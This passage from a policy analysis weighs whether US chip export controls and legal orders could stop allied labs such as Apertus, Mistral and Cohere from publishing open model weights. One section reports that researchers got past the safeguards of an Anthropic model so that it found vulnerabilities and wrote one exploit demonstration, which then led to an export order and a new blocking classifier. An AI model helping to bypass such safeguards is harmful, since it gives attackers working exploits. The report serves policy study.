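| Humain, Saudi Arabia | ALLaM 7B preview, early 2025 | — | — | About 2.2 × 10^23 |

Every chip identified in the table is Nvidia's. Apart from Mistral's, every training run whose total compute is known used less than a tenth of the 10^26 operations at which the AI Diffusion Rule would have controlled closed weights. A developer can therefore depend entirely on American chips while needing relatively few of them.

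### Apertus on the Alps supercomputer

Apertus is the easiest case to check, because its developers publish their training data, code and records along with the weights. They come mainly from two Swiss universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, and from the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre (CSCS), which runs Alps. The larger version has 70 billion parameters, and the first release trained on about 15 trillion tokens:

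- 6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13) ≈ 6.3 × 10^24 operations
- 10^26 ÷ (6.3 × 10^24) ≈ 16

*Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) puts the total slightly higher, at 6.74 × 10^24 operations. The run took about 6 million chip-hours, not counting failures and downtime, on up to 4,096 chips. Each chip therefore averaged 3.1 × 10^14 operations per second, or 32% of its rated peak, so the 40% assumed in earlier calculations is somewhat generous. At this rate, a developer would need about 41,000 H100s, rather than 32,500, to perform 10^26 operations in 90 days.

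Alps has 10,752 of these chips. If CSCS gave the project all of them, it could train another model of the same size in a little over three weeks:

- (6.74 × 10^24) ÷ (10,752 × 3.1 × 10^14) ≈ 2 × 10^6 seconds, or 23 days

A run of 10^26 operations would take more than eleven months, even with no other users. So a ban on new chips would in practice keep Switzerland from training a model with that much compute, but the country could still publish models like Apertus.

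The Swiss project has already come close to testing this. In October 2026 it released Apertus 1.5 after a year without major changes to its cluster (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026, *Apertus 1.5*). The team trained the old 70-billion-parameter model on about 2 trillion more tokens, which needed roughly an eighth of the original computation. The new model can interpret images and audio, accepts inputs four times as long and does better than its predecessor on nearly every benchmark.

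The Swiss team that develops Apertus trails developers elsewhere. In a test of finding and combining information in inputs of 128,000 tokens, Apertus 1.5 70B scored 66%, while Qwen3.5-27B, an open-weight Alibaba model with fewer than half as many parameters, scored 95%. The chips are only part of the reason, since the Swiss team also uses only openly available data and excludes websites that have opted out of AI training.

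The hardware would probably remain useful long after it stopped being competitive. If 5% of the chips in Alps failed each year and CSCS could not replace any, the machine would still have about 8,300 after five years, twice as many as the first Apertus run used. Demand for time on Alps might become a problem before chip failures did. During work on Apertus 1.5, an unrelated project needed the whole machine for about two weeks, and the Apertus team could train only at night and at weekends. If Swiss researchers could not buy new machines, more of them would want time on Alps.

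### Software and repair

The Apertus project also shows how much a lab relies on its American suppliers after the hardware is delivered. *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* (Coles, Schuppli and colleagues, 2026) describes months of faults in the software underneath the model. Its co-authors include an engineer from Nvidia and three from HPE, the American company that built Alps.

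One fault was in an Nvidia library that translates programs into instructions for the chip while a job is running. It crashed only occasionally in small tests, but with thousands of chips at least one copy was almost certain to fail, so large jobs could not start. The engineers installed a newer version of the library and later moved to an Nvidia release that included the fix. Another fault came from an Nvidia driver feature that moves data between two kinds of memory. It flooded some processors with interruptions, and CSCS turned it off until Nvidia supplied a corrected driver.

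CSCS could fix some problems without waiting for Nvidia. Calls from the Nvidia driver could trigger a flaw in the Linux operating system that often crashed machines during long jobs. Linux developers had published a fix in 2022, but Alps was running an older version, so the engineers patched the driver themselves.

An experienced centre could therefore keep a working system running for a long time without American help. It could stop updating the software and reuse the versions it used to train its last model. It would have more trouble with a new model design or a much larger training run, because both expose new faults. A small company without its own systems engineers would run into trouble sooner.

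The Apertus team expected a failure every few hours when it used 4,096 chips, so it saved its progress regularly and kept spare machines ready. If US supply were cut off, CSCS could take spares from the rest of its Alps supercomputer, so new spare parts matter less than the failure rate suggests.

### Mistral's two clusters

Press reports put the number of chips behind Mistral Large 3, the company's main open-weight model of December 2025, at about 3,000 H200s. The figure is Mistral's own: Mistral announced that it had trained the model from scratch on 3,000 of them. The H200 has more memory than the H100 but the same processing speed, so the earlier calculation applies:

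- 3,000 × (3.08 × 10^21) ≈ 9 × 10^24 operations in 90 days

At that rate, Mistral would have needed about two years and eight months to reach 10^26 operations. The model has 41 billion active parameters, so 90 days would have been enough to train it on about 37 trillion tokens, more than twice what Apertus used. The actual training compute depends on how long Mistral trained, but it was probably between a few times 10^24 and 10^25 operations.

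The small number of chips matters more for US leverage than the exact total. Under the AI Diffusion Rule, 3,000 H200s would have used only 6% of a second-group country's cap. A buyer could also have acquired that many over two years without a licence, under the exception for small purchases. Caps of that size would not have stopped Mistral Large 3. To stop it, the US government would have had to refuse Mistral almost all chips before the company bought them.

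Mistral Large 4 used 3,800 Grace Blackwell chips. If each counts as about three H100s, as in CH++'s calculation for Switzerland, the cluster equals about 11,400 H100s:

- 11,400 × (3.08 × 10^21) ≈ 3.5 × 10^25 operations in 90 days

Mistral could reach 10^26 operations on this cluster in about eight and a half months. The cluster has 27% more chips than the one used for Large 3 but nearly four times the processing power, so most of the increase came from newer chips. If Mistral could no longer buy from Nvidia, it would lose access to further gains of this kind. It would keep its present capacity while American and perhaps Chinese competitors moved on to faster hardware.

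The present capacity is still enough to train a very good open-weight model. Mistral trained Large 4 for three more weeks after the public preview and published the weights at the end of October. With the release, it reported a score of 48% on an independent index of coding ability, almost level with the leading open-weight model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.AI.

Mistral also serves customers from the infrastructure it trained the model on. After a ban on new chip sales, each chip it used for a new training run would be one fewer for paying users. The ban could therefore slow the company's research well before any of its chips wore out.

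### Labs that rent

A lab that rents computing avoids buying hardware that soon goes out of date, but it depends on the owner's permission. Cohere is the clearest allied example. According to Shannon (2026), in *Canada's AI data centre push isn't about sovereignty*, the Canadian government gave Cohere C$240 million to pay for computing at an Ontario data centre owned by the American company CoreWeave. Shannon's site campaigns against Canadian data-centre projects, so it is not a neutral source. If the account is right, an American company could switch off computing that Canadian public money paid for.

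Cohere may soon have alternatives to CoreWeave. In September 2026 it signed an agreement to merge with the German developer Aleph Alpha, though regulators still have to approve it (Potter, 2026, *Cohere and Aleph Alpha sign transatlantic AI deal*). Its German backer Schwarz Digits, the technology arm of a large retail group, is looking into computing capacity in Canada (Hemmadi, 2026, *Cohere’s new backer Schwarz Digits is exploring compute capacity in Canada*). Washington would find it harder to give orders to a German provider than to CoreWeave, but the provider would probably still have to buy Nvidia's chips.

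The Prime Minister of Canada's *Canada announces landmark investment in Cohere to scale secure, sovereign AI* (2026) adds that the government will invest up to C$1.6 billion in the company and that Nvidia is investing too. If the United States cut Cohere off from US-controlled chips, Nvidia would lose a customer and part of its investment, so it has a reason to lobby against a cutoff.

Renting chips is also fairly cheap at the scale of most allied labs. An hour on a B300, one of Nvidia's newest chips, cost $7.19 in late November 2026, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). If a B300 does the work of three of the Swiss chips, a training run the size of the first Apertus would take 2 million hours and cost about $14 million. Many data centres in Europe and Asia could supply those hours. To stop such a run, Washington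 would need all of their operators to refuse, including those with no American owner.

### What Moonshot expects to lose

No allied lab has yet lost access to American chips, so the best comparison is Moonshot AI, the Beijing developer of Kimi K3. Moonshot rents its training computing and prefers providers outside China, according to *US Chip Curbs Are Stalling China's Next AI Models* (Faisal, 2026). The November 2026 rule on data centres that serve Chinese companies threatens that supply. Moonshot usually leaves six months between major releases and expects this to grow to a year or more if it loses all overseas computing, The Business Times reported, citing people familiar with the matter.

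The delay is a company's expectation, passed on by unnamed people, and nobody has yet observed it. Moonshot's other sources of chips are also in dispute. In July 2026 the White House's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused it of acquiring servers with restricted Nvidia GB300s and of using more of them in Thailand (ChinaTechNews.com, *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3*, 2026). In November, *Documents show Moonshot AI renting Nvidia B300 servers in China* (Stan, 2026) described a Bloomberg report that Moonshot had agreed to rent 32 B300 servers in China. Moonshot disputes the documents. At the usual eight chips per server, the deal would cover 256 chips, about a fifteenth of the number Mistral used for Large 4.

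Moonshot has kept looking abroad. Two weeks before the new rule took effect, Hess (2026), in *Moonshot AI reportedly seeking access to Nvidia GPUs through European neoclouds*, reported that it wanted to use Nvidia chips in Europe. (A neocloud is a cloud company that specialises in renting out AI chips.)

The prediction is still informative, because Moonshot has alternatives that allied labs lack. It can buy Chinese chips without regard to US objections and rent computing from other Chinese companies. If it still expects to take twice as long, an allied lab that rented all its computing and suddenly lost it would probably do worse. Mistral and the Swiss team would do better than such a lab, because they could still use the chips in their own countries. A lab's dependence thus has more to do with who controls the chips it already uses than with whether it can buy more.

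### Chips from other makers

Switching from Nvidia to another American company would not free a developer from US export controls, which also cover advanced chips from AMD, Google and Cerebras. K2 Think's developers have offered it on Cerebras systems, so even a lab that runs its models without Nvidia may still depend on US-controlled chips.

Huawei is the main supplier outside US control. Its Ascend chips can train large models, but Moonshot's expectation suggests that Chinese labs cannot get enough chips of sufficient quality at home. Huawei would have little reason to send large numbers to Europe while China is short of them. Buyers would also take a legal risk, since BIS warned in May 2025 that using certain Ascend chips could violate US export law. A company such as G42, which scrapped Huawei servers to gain access to Nvidia's chips, would be giving up that access if it returned to Huawei.

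Companies in allied countries have made more progress with chips for running finished models than with chips for training them. Rebellions and FuriosaAI in South Korea, Axelera in the Netherlands and VSORA in France have all concentrated on running models. After a cut-off, their chips could be used to serve customers, which would free Nvidia chips for training. Mistral would benefit because it uses the same infrastructure for both.

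They might still be within Washington's reach, however. The most advanced factories, such as those of TSMC in Taiwan and Samsung in South Korea, use American equipment, so the foreign direct product rule could also cover a sufficiently powerful Korean or European chip. A country could escape US control completely only if it had its own chip design and a factory without American tools, and no US ally has both at this level.

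### Getting by with less computing

Better design can replace a good deal of hardware. Mistral Large 3, like Kimi K3, uses only a small part of its parameters for each token (41 billion of 675 billion), so it needs about a sixteenth of the operations of a model of the same size that uses them all. It also needs fewer operations per token than Apertus, which uses all of its 70 billion parameters. The Swiss team behind Apertus changed the model's structure and training method instead, which Hernández-Cano and colleagues found improved efficiency by 30–40% in smaller test models.

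The same approach has helped the Chinese lab Z.AI, which released GLM-5.4 in November 2026. Its base model has 750 billion parameters, and the company credits a new design with making it as good as models roughly three to four times as large, The Business Times reported. Such improvements would help a lab short of chips keep producing good models, but they would not close the gap for long, because competitors with more chips can adopt the same design.

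Distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the answers of a more capable one, also reduces the computing needed. But a lab that distils a closed American model depends on an American company for access to that model. OpenAI and Anthropic have been making their models harder to distil, and their safeguards are part of the reason Z.AI's larger model, GLM-5.5, missed its planned release in November. A lab can avoid this dependence by distilling an open-weight model whose licence allows it, though that model will be somewhat less capable.

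The greatest saving comes from starting with somebody else's weights. Suppose an allied lab fine-tuned Kimi K3, with its 104 billion active parameters, on 100 billion tokens:

- 6 × (1.04 × 10^11) × 10^11 ≈ 6 × 10^22 operations
- (6.2 × 10^22) ÷ (3.08 × 10^21) ≈ 20 H100s for 90 days

In practice the lab would need more chips, because the chips also have to hold the model in memory. At one byte for each of its 2.8 trillion parameters, K3 would fill the memory of 35 H100s before any training began, and training needs several times that much memory. But a few hundred chips would be plenty, and many universities have that many. No plausible limit on chip exports could keep allied labs from publishing adapted Chinese models.

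Allied developers already use Chinese weights, as MBZUAI and G42 did for the first K2 Think. A less visible example is Apertus, whose team trained its own model from scratch but, according to Coles and colleagues, chose a classifier based on Qwen3-32B to label its fine-tuning data.

However, governments that pay for a national model may not accept one built on a foreign model. South Korea eliminated the internet company Naver from its national-model competition in January 2026 because one component of Naver's entry used weights from Qwen. The developers with the most public backing are therefore the least free to use the cheapest substitute, which is to build on an existing foreign model.

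### Which developers a cut-off would stop

Allied labs need American chips to keep up with the leading developers, but the claim that they need new American chips to publish another useful model is much weaker.

A ban on new chip sales would barely affect Apertus for several years, since the project uses less than half of a machine that Switzerland already owns. TII and MBZUAI could probably also keep releasing models of their current size, using chips already in the UAE or rented elsewhere. Black Forest Labs is harder to judge because little is public about its hardware. It makes image models, which generally need far less computing than large language models, so a modest amount of rented capacity would probably be enough.

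Mistral would slow down because it would have to divide a fixed number of chips between research and serving customers, though it could still train more models of Large 4's size. The South Korean and Japanese teams would be in a similar position if domestic data centres let them keep using chips already installed.

A ban on chip sales to Canadian buyers might barely affect Cohere, because CoreWeave would already have the chips in Ontario. An order for American cloud companies to stop serving Cohere would be far more serious. If Cohere has little computing capacity elsewhere, its large training runs would stop until it found another provider, perhaps through Schwarz.

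Humain and G42 would lose the most from a ban on new sales, which would stop their expansion at once because their planned data centres need far more chips than they have received. But those data centres are mostly for selling computing to others. Training the largest open-weight model from either country in the table would take only about 2,000 H100s for 90 days, so even in the Gulf a cut-off would hurt the data-centre business well before it stopped anyone from training an open-weight model.

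## Whether US law could forbid a foreign lab to publish its weights

US export law does not currently stop a lab in Paris, Seoul or Abu Dhabi from posting its model weights online, although Washington could withhold the American chips the lab depends on. To forbid publication, the US government could control the weights themselves, attach a condition to the chips, or send an order to a single company. A condition on the chips has the firmest legal basis, but only for buyers who already need a licence.

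### The exclusion for published information

The Export Administration Regulations (EAR) broadly exclude published technology and software. Under section 734.7 in the eCFR, a developer can publish on a public website, through a public library, at an open trade show or through a subscription that anyone may buy. Once the developer has published something in one of these ways, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has no jurisdiction over it.

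The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) could narrow this exclusion, and has already made two exceptions to it. Its *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations* states that this part of the regulations describes how much of its legal authority BIS has used, and that statutes set the limits of that authority.

One exception covers published encryption software, which stays under the EAR until its source code, the version that programmers write and read, meets some extra conditions. Until then, under the encryption rule of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), putting the code on a website counts as an export unless the person posting it takes adequate precautions against unauthorised transfers. In the 1990s this amounted to a licence requirement for publishing strong encryption. Since 2021 a developer has only had to email the code's web address to BIS and the National Security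 Agency, and only if the code uses non-standard cryptography.

The other exception covers files posted online in a format that a 3D printer or computer-controlled machine tool can use directly to produce a firearm or its frame or receiver. The State Department used to control these files. BIS took full control of them in 2021, after a court vacated an injunction that had blocked the transfer (Bureau of Industry and Security, *Control of Firearms, Guns, Ammunition and Related Articles*, 2021).

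The gun-file exception is the better analogy for model weights, because both gun files and weights are valuable for what a machine does with them. Hardly anyone reads a gun file, whereas programmers read encryption source code to learn how it works.

A similar exception for weights would take more drafting now that BIS has deleted ECCN 4E091, the control-list entry for the weights of large closed models:

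1. BIS would need a new list entry. Items under the EAR that are not on the control list fall into a residual class, EAR99, and need no licence for most buyers. BIS also has a temporary series of entries for items it has not yet classified permanently. In 2020 it used that series for software that automatically analyses satellite and other geospatial images.
2. It would have to add a paragraph to section 734.7 to keep published weights under the EAR.
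3. It would need jurisdiction over models trained abroad. In November 2026 BIS deleted the rule that treated a data centre as a plant producing weights, so it would have to restore that rule or write another.
4. It would have to choose the destinations that need a licence. China alone might be enough, because anything on an open website is available there too.

Even without a new rule on foreign training, the control would apply to some foreign models, because the EAR cover everything located in the United States, whatever its origin. If a French lab uploads its weights to a server in Virginia, that copy is an item in the United States, and BIS has long treated offering software for download abroad as an export, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*. BIS would have no jurisdiction over a copy on a server in Lyon, so the control would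 mostly move foreign models off American websites.

A rule on foreign training would let BIS claim jurisdiction over the copy in Lyon as well. BIS would then have to enforce an American ban on publication against a French company acting lawfully in France. American developers could challenge the exception as a restriction on speech if it covered them too.

### A condition attached to the chips

BIS can write conditions into an export licence, and breaking a condition violates the EAR. The seller usually holds the licence, so Nvidia would have to tell the lab about the condition, and BIS could require the lab to accept it in writing.

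Export law has long regulated what buyers do with a product as well as who they are. The EAR restrict exports of even ordinary goods if the seller knows that the buyer will use them for nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. Recent chip rules also apply after delivery. For sales of the H200 and similar chips to China, the Bureau of Industry and Security requires the buyer to screen its remote customers and the applicant to list remote users connected with China, Russia and six other places. According to Morrison Foerster, the November 2026 control on data centres that serve Chinese companies binds even chip holders who had no part in the original sale.

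Those conditions concern who uses the chips. The nearest precedent for regulating what the chips compute is paragraph 7 of the AI Diffusion Rule's conditions, which would have stopped approved operators from training very large closed models in second-group countries without permission. In the same rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) advised suppliers to treat it as a warning sign if certain foreign companies wanted computing services to train such a model. If BIS can forbid a training run because the model would be too powerful, it can probably forbid one because the developer plans to publish the weights.

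Publication itself is harder to cover, since it takes place after the chips have finished their work and the lab can do it from an ordinary laptop. BIS could word the condition in two ways:

- The buyer may not use the chips to train a model that it intends to publish. This regulates the use of the chips, as export controls normally do. But a lab that decides to publish only after training has not broken it.
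- The buyer may not publish any model trained on the chips. This closes the gap, but it regulates what the buyer does with a product of the chips, so it depends on a broader reading of BIS's powers.

The AI Diffusion Rule's conditions on investment and human rights give the broader reading some support, though no court reviewed them. The Export Control Reform Act calls for controls only to the extent necessary for national security or foreign policy. BIS could argue that a chip contributes to China's military power if a lab uses it to train a model that the Chinese military can download.

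A foreign lab would struggle to contest that argument in an American court. The act exempts BIS's decisions from review under the Administrative Procedure Act, the usual basis for suing federal agencies. The lab could still argue that BIS had gone beyond the statute altogether, but that is a much harder case to win.

Evasion may be a bigger problem for BIS than lawsuits. Suppose a licence forbids an Emirati lab to publish any model trained with more than 10^25 operations on the licensed chips. The lab wants to publish a model that needs 2 × 10^25:

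- 9 × 10^24 operations on the licensed chips
- 1.1 × 10^25 operations on chips that it bought earlier or rents elsewhere

The lab complies with the condition and can publish its weights. To prevent this, BIS would have to count all training operations, wherever they took place, as it did in the notes to 4E091. It would also need access to the lab's training records, since nobody can tell from the finished weights which chips produced them.

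BIS could try this with labs in the Gulf or Singapore without changing the regulations, but for labs in France, Canada, Japan and South Korea it would first have to create a licence requirement. A condition on new licences also would not cover chips a lab already owns.

### The June 2026 order to Anthropic

BIS can also impose a licence requirement by sending a company an "is informed" letter, without amending any regulation. BIS has used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China, and in June 2026 it used one against an American AI developer.

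On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of the same underlying model. Claude Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards against misuse. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer and was available only to selected partners for defensive cybersecurity. Researchers at Amazon then got past some of Fable 5's safeguards and had it identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. *Redeploying Fable 5*, Anthropic's later account, describes these findings as routine defensive work.

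The government took them more seriously. David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, said that officials had asked Anthropic to fix the fault or withdraw the model and that the company had refused (Rozenshtein, 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*). A senior official blamed the company's "recklessness" for the order that followed (Lawrence, 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*).

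Anthropic received the letter, signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June. Heal Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that it required Anthropic to get a licence before sharing either model with any foreign national anywhere in the world, including its own foreign employees in the United States. The requirement would last until BIS sent another letter, and violations could bring criminal and civil penalties.

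Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same day, said that the company disagreed but was complying. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality as they logged in, so it switched off both models for everyone, including Americans.

Commerce relied on two provisions. One allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other lets BIS require a licence where there is an unacceptable risk that an item will go to military-intelligence users in certain countries. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the second provision concerns countries such as Russia and China, while the order covered foreigners of every nationality. Commerce did not explain in the letter which military-intelligence uses it feared.

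A deeper problem with the order is that a foreigner who uses Fable 5 sends it a question and receives an answer, but never receives the weights. BIS had treated cloud computing as a service outside the EAR, and had concluded in 2016 that potential access to technology does not by itself release it. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which Rozenshtein takes as a sign that its members thought existing law did not cover it. Commerce could reply that users can distil a model from its answers. The counterargument in Harvard Law Review is that programmers can also recover source code from a finished program, with difficulty, yet the EAR do not treat showing a foreigner the program as an export of its source code.

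The objection seems strong, but no court ruled on it. Legion LegalTech, an American company whose product relied on Fable 5, sued on 23 June. MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5* (2026) reports the company's claim that the order exceeded the Export Control Reform Act and two other laws. Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026) reports that the company dropped the suit after the government lifted the order.

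Meanwhile, Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. Anthropic said the classifier blocked the Amazon technique in more than 99% of cases. On 26 June the government let a group of American organisations use Mythos 5 again. On 30 June it withdrew the licence requirement for both models, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day.

According to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026), Lutnick's second letter tied the decision to commitments from Anthropic. The company would look for and fix security risks, report malicious activity, and work with the government on protocols for Fable, Mythos and future models. Lutnick kept the option of reimposing the controls. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic also promised officials computing power for government tests and earlier access to powerful new models.

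Officials used a doubtful legal theory to take a product with hundreds of millions of users off the market in an evening, and within three weeks they had commitments covering models that did not yet exist. The company complied before it raised its objections. This is strong evidence of what the government can do quickly to a developer in the United States.

### Why a letter would work less well on a foreign lab

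| | Anthropic in June 2026 | A French lab about to publish |
|---|---|---|
| Location of the company and its staff | Mainly the United States | France |
| Legal status of the model | Developed in the United States, so under the EAR | Outside the EAR if the lab trained it and keeps it in France |
| Effect of publication on that status | None, because the weights stayed private | BIS has no jurisdiction over published weights |
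| What a successful order stops | All use of the model | The release, if the order comes first; afterwards, only new downloads from sites that obey |
| Penalties for refusal | Prosecution and fines at home | Loss of American suppliers, customers and assets |

Harvard Law Review suggests that Anthropic could have relied on the exclusion for published software. That argument is weak for Anthropic, which never released its weights to the public, but it would be much stronger for an open-weight lab, because releasing weights to everyone is what section 734.7 describes.

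The June case also shows that an order to one company has little effect on models that are already public. Anthropic tested several older models, including Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.7, on the Amazon findings and reported that all of them could reproduce the one demonstration of an exploit. Anthropic had an interest in that result, but if it is right, anyone who lost access to Fable 5 could have obtained the same demonstration with another model.

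Washington could instead send letters to American companies that the foreign lab depends on. A letter to Nvidia could require a licence for sales to one French lab, and BIS could then attach a condition to that licence without imposing a new rule on all of France. But the existing provisions for such letters mostly cover specific dangers, such as weapons programmes or military intelligence. BIS would have to argue that selling chips to the French lab created an unacceptable risk of that kind because foreign intelligence services could download the lab's models. That argument is strained, though BIS relied on a similar one in June and Anthropic complied.

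Officials may not need a letter. Sobhan reports that OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at the government's request. A foreign lab that wants to keep buying chips might also comply with such a request, but it would have no legal duty to keep its weights private.

### The free-speech objection

The First Amendment to the US Constitution protects speech from government restriction. How far it protects a release of weights depends on whether weights count as speech and on who is suing.

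American courts have treated source code as speech since the encryption disputes of the 1990s. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program and challenged the requirement to get a licence first. In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), a panel of the federal appeals court for the western states ruled for him two to one. The majority reasoned that programmers use source code to exchange ideas, and that officials had too much discretion over whether he could publish it. The full court then withdrew that ruling and agreed to rehear the case, but the government relaxed its encryption rules before the court could decide.

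The other case set a firmer precedent. Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs online for a course on computers and the law. Officials let him export a printed textbook chapter containing source code but required a licence for programs in electronic form. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), another federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code. It added that the government may regulate what code does if it has a substantial interest and restricts no more speech than necessary.

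Weights fit this reasoning only partly. Researchers study them and share them to communicate results, but nobody can read a trillion numbers as an explanation of how to do something. They resemble a finished program more than source code, and the panel in *Bernstein* expressly left open whether finished programs are protected. Courts can also restrict programs that count as speech. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), a federal appeals court in New York accepted that a program for decrypting DVDs was speech but upheld an order forbidding a magazine to post it. The government would have a good chance of defending a narrow limit on weights if it could show that a model gave serious help with weapons, but less chance of defending a general ban on large open models.

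A foreign lab may be unable to raise a First Amendment objection. In *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society International* (2020), the Supreme Court ruled 5–3 that foreign organisations operating abroad have no First Amendment rights. The case concerned a requirement that groups receiving American money to fight HIV and AIDS adopt a policy opposing prostitution. The Court had struck down the requirement for American groups in 2013, but in 2020 it allowed the government to apply it to their foreign affiliates.

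The comparison with chip licences is close, because in both cases the government offers a foreign organisation something valuable in return for limits on what it says or publishes. One offer is money and the other is permission to buy a product, but the foreign organisation has no First Amendment right to assert in either case. An American subsidiary would have its own rights but could not claim them on behalf of its parent in Paris. American researchers who helped to develop the model could sue if the limits stopped them from publishing their own work.

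People in the United States who want to download the model have a separate claim. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law that required the post office to hold communist propaganda from abroad unless the addressee asked for it. The Court relied on the recipients' rights, so it did not matter whether the foreign senders had any. In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), the Court required people who sue as listeners to show a concrete, specific connection to the speaker. A university group that already builds on a French lab's models would have a better case than someone who is only curious about the lab's next model.

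If the government ordered New York-based Hugging Face to remove a foreign model, the company could bring the strongest challenge, because it would be an American company defending what it distributes. The government would cite *TikTok v. Garland* (2025), in which the Supreme Court upheld a law that forced TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or lose American hosting and distribution. The Court stressed China's potential access to Americans' personal data. Removing a French lab's weights would need a different justification, because downloading them gives the French government no such access.

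The objection is therefore strongest against an order to an American website and much weaker against a condition in an Emirati lab's chip licence. An American researcher could object that the condition kept the lab's next model from reaching the United States, but a court might well conclude that the lab had chosen to give up publication in return for chips.

### What European law would add

A limit on publication would not directly conflict with the EU's AI Act, because the act permits but does not require developers to publish weights. The act does exempt developers from most of its technical documentation requirements if they release a general-purpose model under a free and open-source licence, with public weights and information about the model. They must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the model's training data.

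That exemption does not cover models with "systemic risk", which the act presumes for any model trained with more than 10^25 operations. Their developers must test for serious risks, reduce them, protect the model against theft and report serious incidents, whether or not they publish the weights. The first version of Apertus falls below that line, while Mistral Large 4 could be above it. The European Commission can also order a developer to restrict or withdraw a model, and it could cite that power if Washington tried to impose a limit on a European lab.

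A French lab could comply with both legal systems if it agreed to keep its weights private in exchange for American chips. It would lose the exemption from documentation, but that is a small loss compared with losing the chips.

The EU could create a direct conflict with US law through its blocking statute, a 1996 regulation that forbids European companies to comply with certain foreign laws. It covers only the laws listed in its annex, which are mainly American sanctions on Cuba and Iran and do not include US export controls on chips. The Commission can add laws to the annex if neither the European Parliament nor the member states object. Adding the renewed American sanctions on Iran took about two months in 2018.

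If the Commission listed an American limit on publishing weights, a European lab would break EU law by obeying it and risk its supply of chips by refusing. The lab could ask the Commission for permission to comply by arguing that refusal would seriously damage its interests. The Court of Justice of the EU also softened the statute in 2021, in a dispute between Deutsche Telekom's German subsidiary and the Iranian bank Melli, by ruling that national courts must weigh its purpose against the losses a company would suffer by defying American law. In 2018 several large European companies, including the oil company Total, left Iran despite the statute because they had more to lose in the United States.

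## Whether a threat to withhold chips would keep weights unpublished

The European companies that left Iran in 2018 compared what they earned there with what they stood to lose in the United States. An allied lab would make a similar comparison if Washington told it to keep its weights private or lose access to US chips. The threat would probably work on a lab with a large order outstanding, but much less well on one that already has the chips it needs. One lab's refusal would be enough to put a model into circulation.

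### What makes economic pressure work

A threat to withhold chips has to meet five conditions to work. The lab must know exactly what the United States wants, and American officials must be able to see whether it has complied. Losing the chips must hurt the lab, and the United States must be willing to accept its own losses from withholding them. The lab must also expect to keep its chips if it complies.

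The economist Thomas Schelling pointed out that a threat offers a choice only if it comes with an assurance that compliance will end the matter. Building on this, *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances*, by Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro, argues that power makes a country's threats more believable but its assurances less so, because a strong country can always make another demand. The evidence is a survey of Americans about a hypothetical dispute with China, a situation quite different from a company's decision about a product. Pauly (2025), in *The Art of Coercion*, finds that strong states succeed only about a third of the time when they try to coerce others, often because the target expects punishment whatever it does. His main cases are nuclear weapons programmes, where governments had far more at stake than a lab does with a model.

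Research on economic sanctions is more encouraging for Washington. According to *Sanction threats* (Morgan, 2025), threatened sanctions often work where imposed ones fail. That matters here because a limit on releasing weights can succeed only at the threat stage. *Serious About Sanctions*, in The National Interest, adds that sanctions against allies are rarer than those against adversaries but far more successful, because an adversary expects further clashes and fears that giving in now will weaken it later. Statistical studies disagree about whether allies give in more often.

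*Weaponized Interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) is the best-known account of how a country turns trade links into pressure. It uses the term "chokepoint effect" for a state's ability to cut others off from a network, which requires legal authority over the network's central points and domestic institutions able to use that authority. The United States has both for AI chips. But a lab passes this chokepoint when it buys the chips, before training a model on them, and the finished weights never pass through it.

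### A clear demand, and detection that comes too late

A demand that labs not publish dangerous models is too vague to enforce. Washington would have to set a threshold that a lab can check, such as a number of training operations or a score on a test, and decide whether it also applies to fine-tuned versions. A limit on training operations is clear but, like the threshold in the AI Diffusion Rule, only a rough guide to danger. A test score fits the purpose better, but a lab would not know until late in a project whether it could publish the model.

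Officials would easily notice a release, since a lab that publishes weights wants people to find them, but by then it would be too late to undo. G42, by contrast, could still remove its Huawei servers when Washington objected. A public preview like Mistral Large 4's would give officials some warning, but a lab that expected them to object could skip it.

Washington has a good reason to threaten the lab before it releases the weights. Once they are published, cutting off the lab's chips would cost American companies a customer without recovering the weights, which weakens the threat. Officials might well go through with it anyway to warn other labs, but the lab has grounds to doubt that they would.

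### The lab's calculation

A simple model makes the comparison explicit. A lab publishes if

G > p × V

where G is what it gains by publishing, p is the probability that the United States punishes it, and V is the value of the chips it would then lose. V is less than the purchase price, because a lab that never receives its chips keeps the money. What it loses is the extra value the chips would have brought.

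The dollar figures and probabilities that follow are illustrative. Suppose each chip is worth $20,000 more to the lab than it costs, publishing the weights is worth $100 million in customers, recruits and public support, and the lab puts the chance of punishment at 50%.

Take a lab with 30,000 chips installed and 30,000 on order. An export ban stops only the order:

- V = 30,000 × $20,000 = $600 million
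- p × V = 0.5 × $600 million = $300 million

The lab keeps its weights private. It would do so even if it thought the chance of punishment was only 20%, because it breaks even at about 17% ($100 million ÷ $600 million).

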